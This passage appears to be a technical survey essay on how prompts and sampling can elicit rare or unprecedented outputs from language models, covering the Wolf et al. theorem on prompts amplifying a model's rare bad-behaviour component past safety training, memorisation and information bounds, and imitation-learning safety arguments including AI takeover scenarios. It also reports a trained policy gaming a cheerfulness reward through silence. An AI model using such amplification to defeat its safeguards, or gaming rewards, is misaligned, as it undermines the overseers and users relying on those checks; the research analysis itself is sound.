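A tester who stopped after ten sentences would see almost no effect, but the rare component dominates by the twenty-fifth. If the component's weight were a thousand times smaller, plain sampling would take a thousand times as many attempts to produce it, while the prompt would need only seven more sentences. At a weight of 10⁻³⁰, sampling would take 10³⁰ attempts on average, and the prompt would need 70 sentences.

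The theorem itself concerns average behaviour, scored from −1 for the worst to 1 for the best. It assumes that text written by the rare component keeps favouring that component by more than b nats per sentence on average, however long the text becomes. Some prompt of length

(1/b) × (ln(1/a) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

then brings the model's average score to within ε of the rare component's bad behaviour. In the example above, with ε at 0.1, the prompt needs 25 sentences.

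Wolf and colleagues extended the theorem to several standard safeguards. If the developer places instructions before the user's text, the required prompt grows roughly in proportion to the length of those instructions. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for the common component, so the user's text has to outweigh them. If the service generates 1,000 replies and shows the best-behaved one, the prompt needs only ln(1,000) ÷ b more sentences, or about seven when b is 1.

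Wolf and colleagues ran their experiments on Meta's Llama 2 models, using traits such as agreeableness. They estimated ln(1/a) at 18 to 30 and b at 5 to 20, which puts even odds at about one to six sentences. In a test with the 13-billion-parameter assistant version, the fitted value was three sentences, and the model's behaviour changed after about that many. The values of a and b are rough because nobody can extract the components from a model, so the experiments used separately trained copies instead.

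Wolf and colleagues also found that b was about five times as large in the assistant model as in the raw one. This suggests that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour. For instance, if training reduced a from one in a thousand to one in a billion while raising b from 1 to 5, the prompt needed for even odds would shrink from seven sentences to just over four. They present this effect as a conjecture.

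### Later tests of the mixture model

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a similar Bayesian formula on Llama-3.1-8B and two other small models. They put up to 128 example answers in the prompt, mostly to yes-or-no questions about personality and attitudes, and measured how often the model answered in the same way. As the number of examples grew, that share rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off, as in the table above. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with results it had not been fitted to. But they had chosen tasks on which they expected the models to approach 100% within 128 examples, so the results don't show how many behaviours respond like this.

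Each additional example also counted for less than the one before. The logarithm of the odds grew in proportion to Nᶜ, where N is the number of examples and c is below 1, instead of in proportion to N. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), which studies how models learn the structure of a graph from the prompt, uses the same kind of curve. If g is the strength of the evidence, the number of examples at the tipping point is

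N = (ln(1/a) ÷ g)^(1/c)

When a is one in a billion, g is 1 and c is one half, the tipping point rises from 21 examples to about 430. When a is 10⁻¹⁸, it rises from 42 to about 1,720. A limit on prompt length would therefore give more protection than the original theorem suggests. Even so, doubling the surprisal of the rare component only quadruples the required prompt length, while each extra bit of surprisal doubles the number of samples needed.

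Other researchers dispute that models treat prompts as evidence in a Bayesian way. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested models for the martingale property. Suppose a model has seen ten coin flips and gives heads a 60% chance on the next one. If the order of the flips doesn't matter, a Bayesian must also give heads a 60% chance on the flip after that, averaged over the possible results of the next flip. In three experiments, Falck and colleagues found that models violated this property. They also found that the models' uncertainty didn't change with more data in the way Bayesian learning predicts, and they concluded that the Bayesian hypothesis is false.

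This casts doubt on the idea that the components behave consistently, with each sentence adding a predictable amount of evidence. If the order of the sentences matters, b may vary from prompt to prompt, making predictions of the required length unreliable. The formula for the odds still holds, because it is a rule of probability that applies to any two components that add up to the model's distribution.

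Even a perfect Bayesian predictor can't be prompted into every possible behavior. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives the example of a predictor that assumes all its data come from one coin with an unknown bias. A long series of flips makes it more certain of one bias, so no series can make it expect a mixture of two coins with different biases. Prompts narrow the range of possibilities on average, although unusual ones can widen it.

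### What reweighting can't create

The mixture theorem describes how a prompt can amplify a component that the model already contains. If the component's initial weight a is zero, a × e^(bn) is zero for every n. The softmax prevents exact zeros, so even a component defined as all the texts that contain a working design for some unknown machine has nonzero weight. But the theorem also requires prompt sentences that keep favouring this component. General remarks about engineering are almost as likely before a design that fails as before one that works, so b would be close to zero.

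Amplification is most worrying for content that the model has learned but been trained to withhold. Some component may produce such content readily, so the prompt only has to favour that component. For an undiscovered solution, a prompt can favour text in the style of brilliant engineers, but that may not be enough. Suppose such text has a weight of one in a million, a reply in that style contains a working design with probability 10⁻²⁰, and no other text contains one. The overall probability then starts at 10⁻²⁶. Favouring the engineers' style can raise it at most a millionfold, to 10⁻²⁰, which is still far too low to find the design by sampling. To raise it further, the prompt would have to include information that distinguishes the working design from the engineers' other ideas.

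## How much of the answer the prompt must supply

If a user pastes in a text and asks a model to repeat it, the model will almost certainly do so, but the user gains nothing. A claim that some prompt makes an output reachable therefore means little unless we know how much of the output was in the prompt.

Researchers who study memorisation have the same problem. Under one definition, a model has memorised a text from its training data if any prompt makes it produce the text exactly. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) object in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* that the prompt might contain the text itself. They count a text as memorised only if a prompt with fewer tokens than the text makes the model produce it under greedy decoding.

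A program searched for prompts that would make Pythia, a family of small open models, produce a given text from a prompt shorter than the text itself. On the version with 1.4 billion parameters, it found such prompts for almost half of a set of famous quotations. It found none for 100 random strings of 3 to 17 tokens or for sentences from news articles published after the models' training. The program could force the models to produce texts they had never seen, but only with prompts at least as long as the text.

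Simple counting predicts this result for the random strings. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 50,000 times as many ten-token strings as shorter prompts. Each prompt has only one output under greedy decoding, so at most about one string in 50,000 can be produced by a shorter prompt, however good the model is. The argument doesn't cover the news sentences, because real sentences are a tiny part of all possible strings. For those, the only evidence is that the search failed to find shorter prompts, and it may have missed some.

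A prompt can supply much less of the answer when the model has memorized it. Picking one quotation out of 10,000 takes about 13 bits, however long the quotation is. Schwarzschild and colleagues got Llama-2-7B-chat to produce a particular 16-word quotation about imperfection by adding two tokens, "Iron" and "imper", to a request for a famous quote. Those tokens were enough to pick out a quotation the model had already stored. An undiscovered solution isn't stored in the model, so a prompt that reliably leads to it has to contain more of the solution itself.

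### The accounting in bits

The general rule needs a reference distribution, which fixes how often each prompt occurs. It could be all the requests that people send to a service. Let p(u) be the share of requests that consist of the prompt u, and p(y | u) the probability of the output y after that prompt. The overall probability p(y) is the sum of p(u) × p(y | u) over all prompts. No single term can exceed the sum, so

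p(y) ≥ p(u) × p(y | u)

The surprisal of a prompt plus the surprisal of y after that prompt is at least the overall surprisal of y. If y has a surprisal of 100 bits overall and 10 bits after some prompt, that prompt must have a surprisal of at least 90 bits. Together, all the prompts that bring y down to 10 bits or less make up at most 2⁻⁹⁰ of requests, however many such prompts there are.

An output's overall probability can be far higher than its probability after one particular prompt. If one request in a million asks for an onion soup recipe, such a recipe has an overall surprisal of about 20 bits, even if it is extremely unlikely after a question about the weather. The request that makes the recipe nearly certain also has a surprisal of about 20 bits, which satisfies the inequality.

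Six tokens are enough for a prompt with 90 bits of surprisal, since each token chosen at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 16.6 bits. But a rare prompt is not necessarily useful. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), a paper on training models to give more varied answers, mentions a method called String Seed of Thought, which adds random strings to prompts. A string of 90 random bits is as rare as a 90-bit hint, but it contains no information about the desired output.

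Prompting therefore moves the search from outputs to prompts. If someone doesn't know which prompt to use and draws prompts at random from the reference distribution, finding the 90-bit prompt takes about 2⁹⁰ tries, and each try needs about 2¹⁰ samples to see whether the output appears. The total is about 2¹⁰⁰ samples, the same as sampling without searching for a prompt.

Knowing part of the answer or getting partial feedback can shorten the search for a prompt. If a 90-bit prompt has nine parts of 10 bits each, and feedback confirms each part separately, finding it takes about 9,200 tries instead of 2⁹⁰. Programs that search for prompts usually have this kind of feedback because they are given the target text and can measure whether its probability rises. That feedback isn't available for an undiscovered solution because nobody has its text.

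Feedback can also put information into a prompt that appears to contain none. If a user tries a million job titles in "You are a ..." and keeps the only one that worked, that selection can account for up to 20 bits of the prompt's effect. Reporting only that prompt would make the output seem much easier to reach than it was.

The number of bits depends on the reference distribution, so anyone who uses the inequality has to fix the distribution before looking for the output. Otherwise they could choose one in which their own prompt is common, and the hint in it would appear to contain no information.

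### Five things a prompt can supply

A prompt can supply the answer, the key idea, a test of success, a role, or a request for many different attempts. Factoring 4,294,967,297 shows how these differ. Pierre de Fermat believed the number was prime, but Leonhard Euler found in 1732 that it equals 641 × 6,700,417. This factorization probably appears many times in the training data of real models. Suppose that a model was trained without it and outputs a random prime from the 6,542 below the number's square root, of which only 641 is a factor.

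| What the prompt supplies | Example | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Only the task | "Find a prime factor of 4,294,967,297." | 1 in 6,542 per guess |
| The answer | "Show that 641 is a factor." | Nearly certain |
| The key idea | "Every prime factor is one more than a multiple of 128." | About 1 in 100 per guess |
| A test of success | "Try the primes in order until one divides it exactly." | Nearly certain, after 116 divisions |
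| A role | "You are an expert in number theory." | 1 in 6,542 per guess, or 1 in 100 if the model recalls the rule about 128 |
| Many different attempts | "List 100 different primes that might work." | About 1 in 65 for the whole list |

The answer is worth 12.7 bits here, since log₂ 6,542 = 12.7. The key idea is worth about 6, because it rules out 63 of every 64 primes. The test contains no information about which prime is right, but it lets the model replace luck with work, provided that the model can divide reliably and has room for 116 divisions. A role can only bring out what the model already knows. (Naming Euler would be closer to a hint, because the factor appears in accounts of his work.)

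Asking for many different attempts helps most when a model keeps repeating the same few guesses. If ten primes make up 99% of a model's answers when it is asked to name a prime, 100 separate samples will contain about one guess outside those ten, while a list of 100 different primes will contain at least 90. *Forty Shades of Blue* similarly argues that repeated sampling is useful for mathematical proofs only if the attempts follow different lines of reasoning.

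Credit for reaching a result depends on who had the information. Someone who doesn't know the answer can still write a test, a role or a request for variety, so the model and its sample budget get the credit for a result obtained that way. The user gets the credit if the prompt contains the answer, and the credit is split if it contains only the key idea. In the example, a user who supplies the rule about 128 contributes 6 bits, and the model still has to find the remaining 6.7.

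How much of the answer the prompt supplies matters for claims about risk. If an expert gets a dangerous design out of a model by explaining the principle behind it, that shows what the expert can do with the model's help. It is weaker evidence of what a novice could do, since a novice couldn't have written the prompt. But once someone finds a short prompt that works, they can publish it, and everyone else can use it without having to work it out themselves.

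### Levin's measure

In the example, more information in the prompt means less computation. Leonid Levin, a computer scientist, devised a measure in the 1970s and 1980s that puts the two on one scale. For a text y, it is

Kt(y) = the minimum of (length of the program in bits + log₂ of its running time)

over all programs that print y. One more bit of program costs as much as a doubling of the running time.

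The reason is the time it takes to search for a program blindly. Suppose a computer runs all programs in parallel and gives each program of length L about 2⁻ᴸ of its time. A program that needs t steps then finishes after about 2ᴸ × t steps in total, and the logarithm of that is L + log₂ t. Finding a prompt and then sampling from it has the same form. Finding the prompt takes 2 to the power of its surprisal tries, each try takes 1/p(y | u) samples, and the logarithm of the total number of samples is the sum of the two surprisals in the inequality.

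In the factoring example, trying the primes in order takes 116 divisions, or 6.9 bits on the logarithmic scale. With the rule about 128, the only candidates up to 641 are 257 and 641, so finding the factor takes two divisions, or 1 bit. The 6-bit hint saves 5.9 bits of running time.

The measure has to include running time because a short description can take too long to carry out. "The smallest prime factor of N" describes a number exactly, but if N is the product of two 300-digit primes, no known method on an ordinary computer would find that number in a reasonable time. Similarly, if a program can carry out the test, "the first text in alphabetical order that passes the test" completely describes a working machine in a few words, but the search would never finish. By contrast, the prompt "count from 1 to 1000", which Schwarzschild and colleagues mention, is short and quick to carry out.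 It makes a model produce far more text than the prompt contains, although the model need not have memorised any of it.

Levin's measure is only a loose guide to language models. It assumes a machine that follows any program exactly, while a model may misread a prompt, make mistakes or run out of space. Nor can anyone compute the measure exactly for any interesting text. In practice, it is useful as a reminder that a prompt that states a goal precisely may describe the answer completely and still leave the model nearly all the work of producing it.

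### Asking for something new

Prompts that simply ask for originality supply the least of the answer. They are also common, which limits how much they can raise the probability of any particular output. If one request in a thousand asks for something original, the output's average probability across those requests can be at most a thousand times its overall probability. That gain of about 10 bits could help greatly with an output at 30 bits but would hardly matter for one at 100.

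There is certainly something to gain, because models use little of what they have. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, had 16 open models write 1.13 million poems in 15 forms on 248 topics. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and Ministral models began 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". The most frequent 1% of content words made up 46% to 62% of all occurrences, compared with 25% in a sample of published human poems. (The human sample had only 1,442 poems. In a larger collection the top 1% contains more words, so part of this gap may come from size alone.)

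The same poems had a long tail of rare words and rhymes. The model with the smallest range still rhymed 3,794 different words, counting only rhymes at most two lines apart. The poems therefore vary far more than a reader of a few dozen would guess. But Matthews and Hamilton counted words and made no claim about quality, and some of the rare words are errors, such as "unrelentless" and "dimened". They conclude that unusual prompts lead to more diverse poems, approaching human diversity, and advise users to ask for unique content. However, they compared poetic forms and models, not ordinary and unusual prompts, so this advice still needs testing.

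Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of the sameness to the tendency of people who rate replies during training to prefer familiar text. They propose a prompt that asks for several answers and their probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". Zhang and colleagues report that, in creative writing, this kind of prompt produces 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of an ordinary request.

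The benefit may come from asking for a list rather than from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared this prompt with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o listed 92.8% of the possible answers after the plain request and 87.2% when it also had to give probabilities. A small Llama model listed 92.4% and 93.8%, respectively. Any list probably helps because the model can see what it has already written and avoid repeating it. This makes repeated sampling less wasteful, but a longer list doesn't improve the individual answers.

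Roles and creative instructions have done worse in tests that also measured quality. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance*, define rarity as the probability of a prompt multiplied by the probability of the answer given that prompt, the same product as in the inequality. In practice they measure novelty as the share of four-word sequences that don't occur in a large public collection of text. They tried several methods on open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and compared the results with ordinary use:

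| Method | Change in novelty | Change in quality on the most unusual quarter of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model a persona | +8% | −11% |
| Alternating between broad and narrow thinking | +16% | −7% |
| Meta-prompting (the model directs "expert" copies of itself) | −11% | −33% |
| Doubling the temperature | +37% | −55% |
| Min-p sampling | −16% | +18% |

None of the methods that made the text more novel also made it better on unusual tasks. This may not hold for larger models, which can follow complicated instructions more reliably. The novelty measure also looks only at wording, so a new idea in ordinary words would score low, and uncreative text can score high. According to Ono Filho (2026), in *Interrupting the Loop*, Saakyan and colleagues collected over 8,000 expert annotations and found that about 91% of the expressions with the most novel word sequences were not creative in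 the experts' judgment.

Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, found that a prompt can change the meaning of a model's answers as well as their wording. They trained a small model to write a short piece of advice, called a primer, for each request. A second, unchanged model then answered the request with the primer in its prompt. They generated 64 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests and counted the answers that were good, unlike the second model's usual ones, and different in meaning from each other. Trained primers gave 22.8 such answers per request. Two methods that train the answering model directly gave 16.4 and 7.6, and primers from an untrained model gave 4.5.

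One request was to imagine arriving in a new era as a time traveller and describe the first thing you notice. The model usually described a shimmering futuristic sky. The primer instructed it to describe an object that shouldn't exist in that era, and suggested a hand-carved wooden tablet that glows blue. The model then described a hand-carved obsidian tablet with glowing strands of metal. The primer supplied the key idea here, and the model developed it. No human supplied the image, so it should be credited to the two models together.

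The primers also worked on four commercial models not used in the training. The number of answers with different meanings rose 4.5 to 10 times, and average quality rose slightly, whereas for the small model it fell from 90.5 to 85.7 out of 100. The primers did elicit different ideas, but these were judged new relative to that model's other answers, and other models rated the quality. Albalak and colleagues acknowledge that a primer can only bring out what the answering model can already produce. If the extra answers are no more likely to solve a hard problem than the usual ones, ten times as many different answers amounts to a gain of 3.3 bits.

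Ono Filho tested whether variety leads to better solutions. He first had raw models continue a story from one opening sentence, and inserted a change of subject every few hundred tokens, such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name,". On a scale from 0 to 10, an automatic judge rated the surprise of short passages at 3.0 with these changes and 1.6 without them. A paragraph break alone had no detectable effect. Some of the measured surprise was false, because the models often copied their own earlier text, which the judge could not see. With the copied passages excluded, a gain of about 1.2 points remained. When the judge read whole documents, the average score was 2.5 or less on every measure, including surprise and coherence, with or without the changes of subject.

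A sampler that favoured unlikely words roughly doubled the share of new four-word sequences but made no detectable difference to the ideas. Prompts unlike anything a person would write also brought no benefit in his tests.

He then gave one of the models a problem with an exact verifier. In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program has to put each into a bin, using as few bins as possible. The model wrote rules for choosing the bin, and he inserted comments suggesting new angles. It wrote an average of 5.1 different working rules per run with the comments and 1.8 without them, but the best rule was no better. When he also cleared the earlier text at each interruption, the best rules improved slightly, but in every condition at most one run in twenty beat a standard rule called best fit.

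The comments supplied variety but no information about which rules pack well. Selection can supply that information. Keeping the best of 1,000 candidates can add up to 10 bits, as much as a good hint, and a search can repeat this as often as the budget allows. Ono Filho points to FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which use a language model to generate candidates and an automatic scorer to select the best. Both systems need a score that distinguishes a slightly better attempt from a slightly worse one. He hasn't yet tested whether changes of subject would help inside such a system.

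## What training on human text implies for unprecedented outputs

A language model first learns to predict text, most of which people wrote. This suggests that unprecedented outputs should be rare. If people would almost never write something, such as a working design for a weapon that nobody has thought of, a model that imitates them well should almost never write it either.

The argument has to be about kinds of output, not exact wording, because almost every long text is new word for word. It also has to allow for human invention. Suppose one page in ten million of human writing is the first description of a working invention. A model that imitated human writing perfectly would then produce such a page once in ten million pages on average, and more often if the prompt resembled an inventor's notebook. So the argument is reassuring only about outputs well beyond what people produce.

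### The case for safe imitation

In the AI Magazine essay *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) apply this reasoning to human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who gained it would then let humanity die out. A program that did both would be easy to tell apart from a person, so training a program to be indistinguishable from people pushes it away from such behaviour. In most of the six counter-arguments they answer, some part of the program takes over the whole to pursue its own goals.

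One of the six arguments, which David Krueger made in 2019, is about going beyond human behaviour. "Achieve X as well as possible" may be simpler to describe than "achieve X as a person would", so an imitator that prefers simple explanations might learn the optimal version. Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator has to explain all its data, including the many cases where people acted less than optimally. They add that even very thorough human work is easy to distinguish from a plan that begins by taking over the world.

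A weakness in the main argument is that no one has ever had the chance to take total control, so past human behaviour doesn't show what someone with that power would do. The claim that few would choose extinction is plausible, but it is a judgement about human nature.

The essay is also too narrow to support the reassuring argument. It is about extinction, not dangerous text, and a good imitator would reproduce the many instructions for making poisons that people have written. It also covers only pure imitators, while most chatbots are trained further, including with reinforcement learning, which Cohen and Hutter consider far more dangerous.

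### A guarantee for a cautious imitator

The strongest form of the argument is a theorem by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It concerns a program that learns to act like a particular person, the demonstrator, and can ask that person for help at any time. The program starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator. Each has a weight, which rises when the model predicts the demonstrator's actions well. At every step, the program does the following:

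1. It selects the models with the highest weights. A model qualifies if its weight is at least α times the total weight of all the models ranked at or above it, where α is a small number that the designer chooses.
2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it.
3. These minimums usually add up to less than one. With the leftover probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

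Suppose one model gives action A a probability of 70% and action B 30%, and another gives each 50%. The program then chooses A 50% of the time, chooses B 30% of the time, and asks for help the other 20%. If any selected model gives an action zero probability, the program never takes that action on its own.

If a bad event would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator acting, the theorem limits its probability when the imitator acts instead. The imitator also asks for help less often over time. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a program that recommends restaurants to three clients, who quit if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The program chose among about half a million models of the demonstrator. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit.

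The guarantee has four conditions. A correct model of the demonstrator has to be on the list, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often infeasible. The designer has to set α well below that model's initial weight w, which nobody knows in advance. The world has to respond to an action the same way regardless of who chose it. The demonstrator also has to remain available.

Even then, the limit is weak. It falls roughly as the inverse cube of the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability, so reducing that probability from 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ lowers the limit only about eightfold. With two possible actions, w at one half, α at 0.005 and 1,000 steps, the formula gives a limit below one only for events that the demonstrator would cause with a probability below about 10⁻⁴²⁸⁰⁰. A cruder argument gives a tighter limit over so few steps. Asking for help can at most double an action's probability,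 so 1,000 steps multiply an event's probability by at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. Neither calculation gives a limit below one for an event with a probability of one in a trillion. Both also leave out a chance of up to α/w, here 1%, that the correct model drops out of the selection.

The theorem is useful mainly because it shows that such an imitator can exist. Ordinary language models don't take the lowest of several probabilities or get a person's input when those probabilities disagree, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

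### Why an ordinary imitator has to hedge

A model that can't ask for help has to spread all its probability over possible continuations, including some that people would never choose. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how this happens in an idealised imitator whose predictions draw on every explanation a computer could run, with more weight on shorter ones.

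If an event E never happened in the training data, adding the clause "but once E has happened, do Z" to a good explanation of how people behave doesn't change how well it fits the data. If the clause adds 30 bits, the amended explanation has at least 2⁻³⁰ times the weight of the original. Once E happens, the imitator therefore does Z with a probability of at least about one in a billion, even if no person ever would.

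More data doesn't help as long as E remains unprecedented. The simplest event yet to occur does become more complex as data accumulates, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

This hedging favours simple behaviour. Z can be a very effective plan if a short program can search for it, but the proof doesn't account for how long that search would take. A real network can't search endlessly, so it would need a much fuller description of a complicated machine. If that description takes 1,000 bits, the argument guarantees only a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for the machine.

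Cohen and colleagues found a simple behaviour of this kind in an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open model. The model wrote conversations between a teacher and a student. They then trained a program to play the teacher and rewarded it when the student's replies were cheerful. The program could depart from Mixtral's own probabilities by at most 10 nats in total per conversation. It learned to say nothing, because the student often replied with silence, which scored as neutral. The first few silences used most of the 10 nats, and Mixtral then tended to continue the pattern by itself.

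Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher repeatedly saying nothing to a student sharing worries. They conclude that Mixtral gives silence more probability than people would, though they estimated the human rate by judgement, without counting.

### What a low training loss rules out

Training reduces a model's average loss, so a low loss might seem to limit how much probability a model can put on things that people never write. The relevant measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from people to the model:

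D = average of ln(human(y) ÷ model(y)) over texts y that people write

This is the model's loss in excess of the lowest possible loss, which only a model that matched people exactly would reach. Suppose people never produce a certain event, but the model produces it with probability q. The model then has only 1 − q left for all the texts that people do write. The best it can do is to share this out in the human proportions, which makes each text 1 − q times as likely as it should be. D is therefore at least −ln(1 − q), and so

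q ≤ 1 − e^−D

For texts of 1,000 tokens, this gives:

| Excess loss per token | D for the whole text | Highest possible q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 10 | 99.995% |
| 0.001 nats | 1 | 63% |
| 0.00001 nats | 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.000000001 nats | 0.000001 | one in a million |

At 0.01 nats per token, the bound excludes practically nothing. Anyone who sampled a model that produced the event 99.995% of the time would notice at once. Ten thousand samples without the event would put q below about 3 in 10,000, a much tighter limit than the loss gives.

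Training also does little to remove a small q. Producing the event once in 10,000 texts raises a model's loss by only about 0.0001 nats per text. Nobody could detect such a small excess, because calculating D requires the true probabilities of human text, which are unknown.

D averages over what people write, so it doesn't directly measure how likely a model is to produce texts they don't write. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, the demonstrator never takes one of two possible actions, and the imitator takes it with a small probability. D is tiny, but the divergence in the other direction, which averages over what the imitator does, is infinite.

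Their earlier theorem on cautious imitators limits the divergence in this other direction. If that divergence is R and the human probability of an event is p, then

q ≤ (R + ln 2) ÷ ln(1/p)

When R is 10 nats, the model can give an event with a human probability of 10⁻³⁰ a probability of up to about 15%. If the human probability p is exactly zero, the model's probability q must also be zero. But language models are trained to reduce D, not R, so training guarantees neither limit.

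### Which rare texts models get wrong

The bounds leave open where a model's misplaced probability goes. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell investigated this in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022), using models of the GPT-2 generation. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so they created an artificial language whose probabilities they could compute. They trained one GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language. Then they trained other models on a million sentences of this output and compared their probabilities with the first model's on 500,000 new sentences.

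The models gave the new sentences too little probability. On average this was inevitable, because the average log ratio of the true to the estimated probabilities is the KL divergence, which is never negative. The rarer a sentence was, the more the models underestimated it, which is a more informative result. Training on up to 30 million sentences reduced the error, but the improvement levelled off.

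The models gave too little probability to rare sentences that made sense and too much to garbled ones. The missing probability had not gone to the most common sentences. LeBrun and colleagues randomly swapped, deleted, inserted and replaced tokens in the test sentences, making up to 30 changes to each. The model's estimates were about right after a few changes and too high after many. Random strings of tokens also got too much probability.

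This is mildly reassuring about dangerous inventions, because a coherent design that people would rarely write is the kind of text to which the models gave too little probability. The excess probability went mostly to gibberish. But the study measured only whether sentences were well formed, not whether their ideas were good. The models were small by today's standards, and LeBrun and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial language probably has less structure than a real one. The errors were also larger when the language was more predictable.

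### Coverage and repeated sampling

For someone who draws many answers and keeps the best, a model's average loss matters less than its coverage, meaning how much probability it places on good responses. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure how far a model falls short of its training data:

shortfall(N) = the chance that data(y | x) ÷ model(y | x) is at least N, for a response y taken at random from the data

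If shortfall(1,000) is 2%, for example, then 2% of the responses in the data are at least 1,000 times rarer in the model's output than in the data. The N in shortfall(N) corresponds to a sample budget. If a good answer makes up 10% of the data's responses to a question and is less than 1,000 times rarer in the model's output, the model produces it at least once in 10,000 samples on average.

Chen and colleagues prove that a small shortfall is both necessary and sufficient for sampling many answers and picking the best to work in general, given a reliable way to pick. They also show how little the average loss reveals about it:

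shortfall(N) ≤ D ÷ (ln N − 1)

With D at 10 nats, this guarantees a shortfall below 10% only when N exceeds about 7 × 10⁴³. D also tends to grow with the length of the text, so the guarantee gets weaker for longer answers.

Models often do much better than this. In a test of small models on graph problems, D grew in proportion to answer length, but the shortfall did not. At large budgets, the shortfall predicted pass@k better than D did. In some runs, D kept improving during training while the shortfall got worse, so the version with the lowest loss would not have been the best for repeated sampling.

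Coverage can improve faster than loss because D depends on the size of every miss, while the shortfall depends only on how many misses are large. If one response in 10,000 has some unusual form, a training set of 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of containing none with that form. In that case, a model that copied the observed frequencies would give the form zero probability, which would make D infinite but the shortfall only 0.01%.

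Training also heavily penalises a model for giving text far too little probability. Suppose a model makes 1% of a million training examples at least 1,000 times less likely than a model that matches the data would. Its total loss on those examples is then higher by at least 10,000 × ln 1,000, or about 69,000 nats. It can offset only a limited amount of this on the other examples, so training that maximises the probability of the data is very unlikely to produce such a model. This argument doesn't depend on the length of the text.

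The proof assumes that training finds the best model in a class that includes a perfect one. For a simplified linear model, Chen and colleagues show that ordinary step-by-step training can leave worse coverage of longer texts, and that rescaling the steps fixes this. They also count only exact texts, so a correct answer in different words doesn't improve a model's score.

We can learn almost nothing about unprecedented outputs from the shortfall, because it is measured only on responses that occur in the data. Two models could have the same shortfall at every N even if one assigns a new weapon design a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the other assigns it 10⁻⁶⁰. Chen and colleagues assume that the data already contain good responses at some reasonable rate, which isn't true when the solution is undiscovered.

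### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

The reassuring argument also assumes that a model of human text needs no more ability than people have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that language models are predictors, not imitators, and that predicting text can require more ability than writing it. For example, someone with a computer can quickly multiply two 300-digit primes and write down the product, followed by the primes. To predict the primes after reading the product, a model must factor it, which is practically impossible with known methods. Similarly, scientists write up a result after doing the experiment, but a model has to predict the result without doing it.

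A perfect predictor of human text would surpass the people who wrote it, but training may not come close to perfection. Suppose a text gives a large number and then one of its prime factors, which is 300 digits long. A model that can't factor the number incurs a loss of about 690 nats on the prime. If one text in a million is like this, the average loss per text rises by only 0.0007 nats, so training does little to favor learning to factor. Skills that help predict many texts are more likely to develop.

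In 2023 Yudkowsky made the related point that a system that can simulate a person planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that this ability needs a goal, a set of possible actions and a model of their effects. When the imitator uses it to predict a person, it works out what that person would do, and nothing carries out the plan. This is a good answer to the fear that the imitator will act on its own plans, but it is less relevant to dangerous text, because a user who wants a weapon design only needs the model to print it.

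Models can also have combinations of knowledge that no single person has. Suppose a weapon depends on two facts, each known to one person in a million. If the two groups are unrelated, the expected number of people who know both, out of eight billion, is 0.008, so probably nobody does. A model trained on texts from both groups may know both facts.

A model can know two such facts without recognising that they belong together. Among a million facts like these there are 5 × 10¹¹ possible pairs, so picking out the right one takes about 39 bits. A user who names both facts in the prompt supplies those bits. Otherwise the model has to recognise the connection, or someone has to search for it. At 39 bits, a very large search could succeed if it had an accurate verifier that takes little compute. If the weapon depended on three such facts, there would be about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ combinations, or 57 bits,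 which is beyond the largest search budgets considered so far. Whether models have found such connections by themselves has to be judged from the record of their discoveries.

### Prompts that nobody would write

Users choose their own prompts, and can describe situations that never occur in the training data. The average loss hardly constrains what a model does then, because it weights each prompt by how often it occurs:

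D = sum over all prompts u of share(u) × (divergence of the replies to u)

Here share(u) is the prompt's frequency in the training data. If that frequency is one in a trillion, and the model's replies differ from human ones by 100 nats, the prompt adds 10⁻¹⁰ nats to the total. A prompt that never occurs adds nothing, whatever the model writes after it.

The model's response to such a prompt therefore depends on how it generalises. In a 2022 story, the writer Gwern Branwen imagined a model that comes to believe its recent actions are part of the origin story of a superintelligence. The model continues the story, takes control of the world and causes human extinction. Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator would continue as a human storyteller would. A human author can describe in general terms how a character takes over a fictional world, but can't write a plan that would work in reality.

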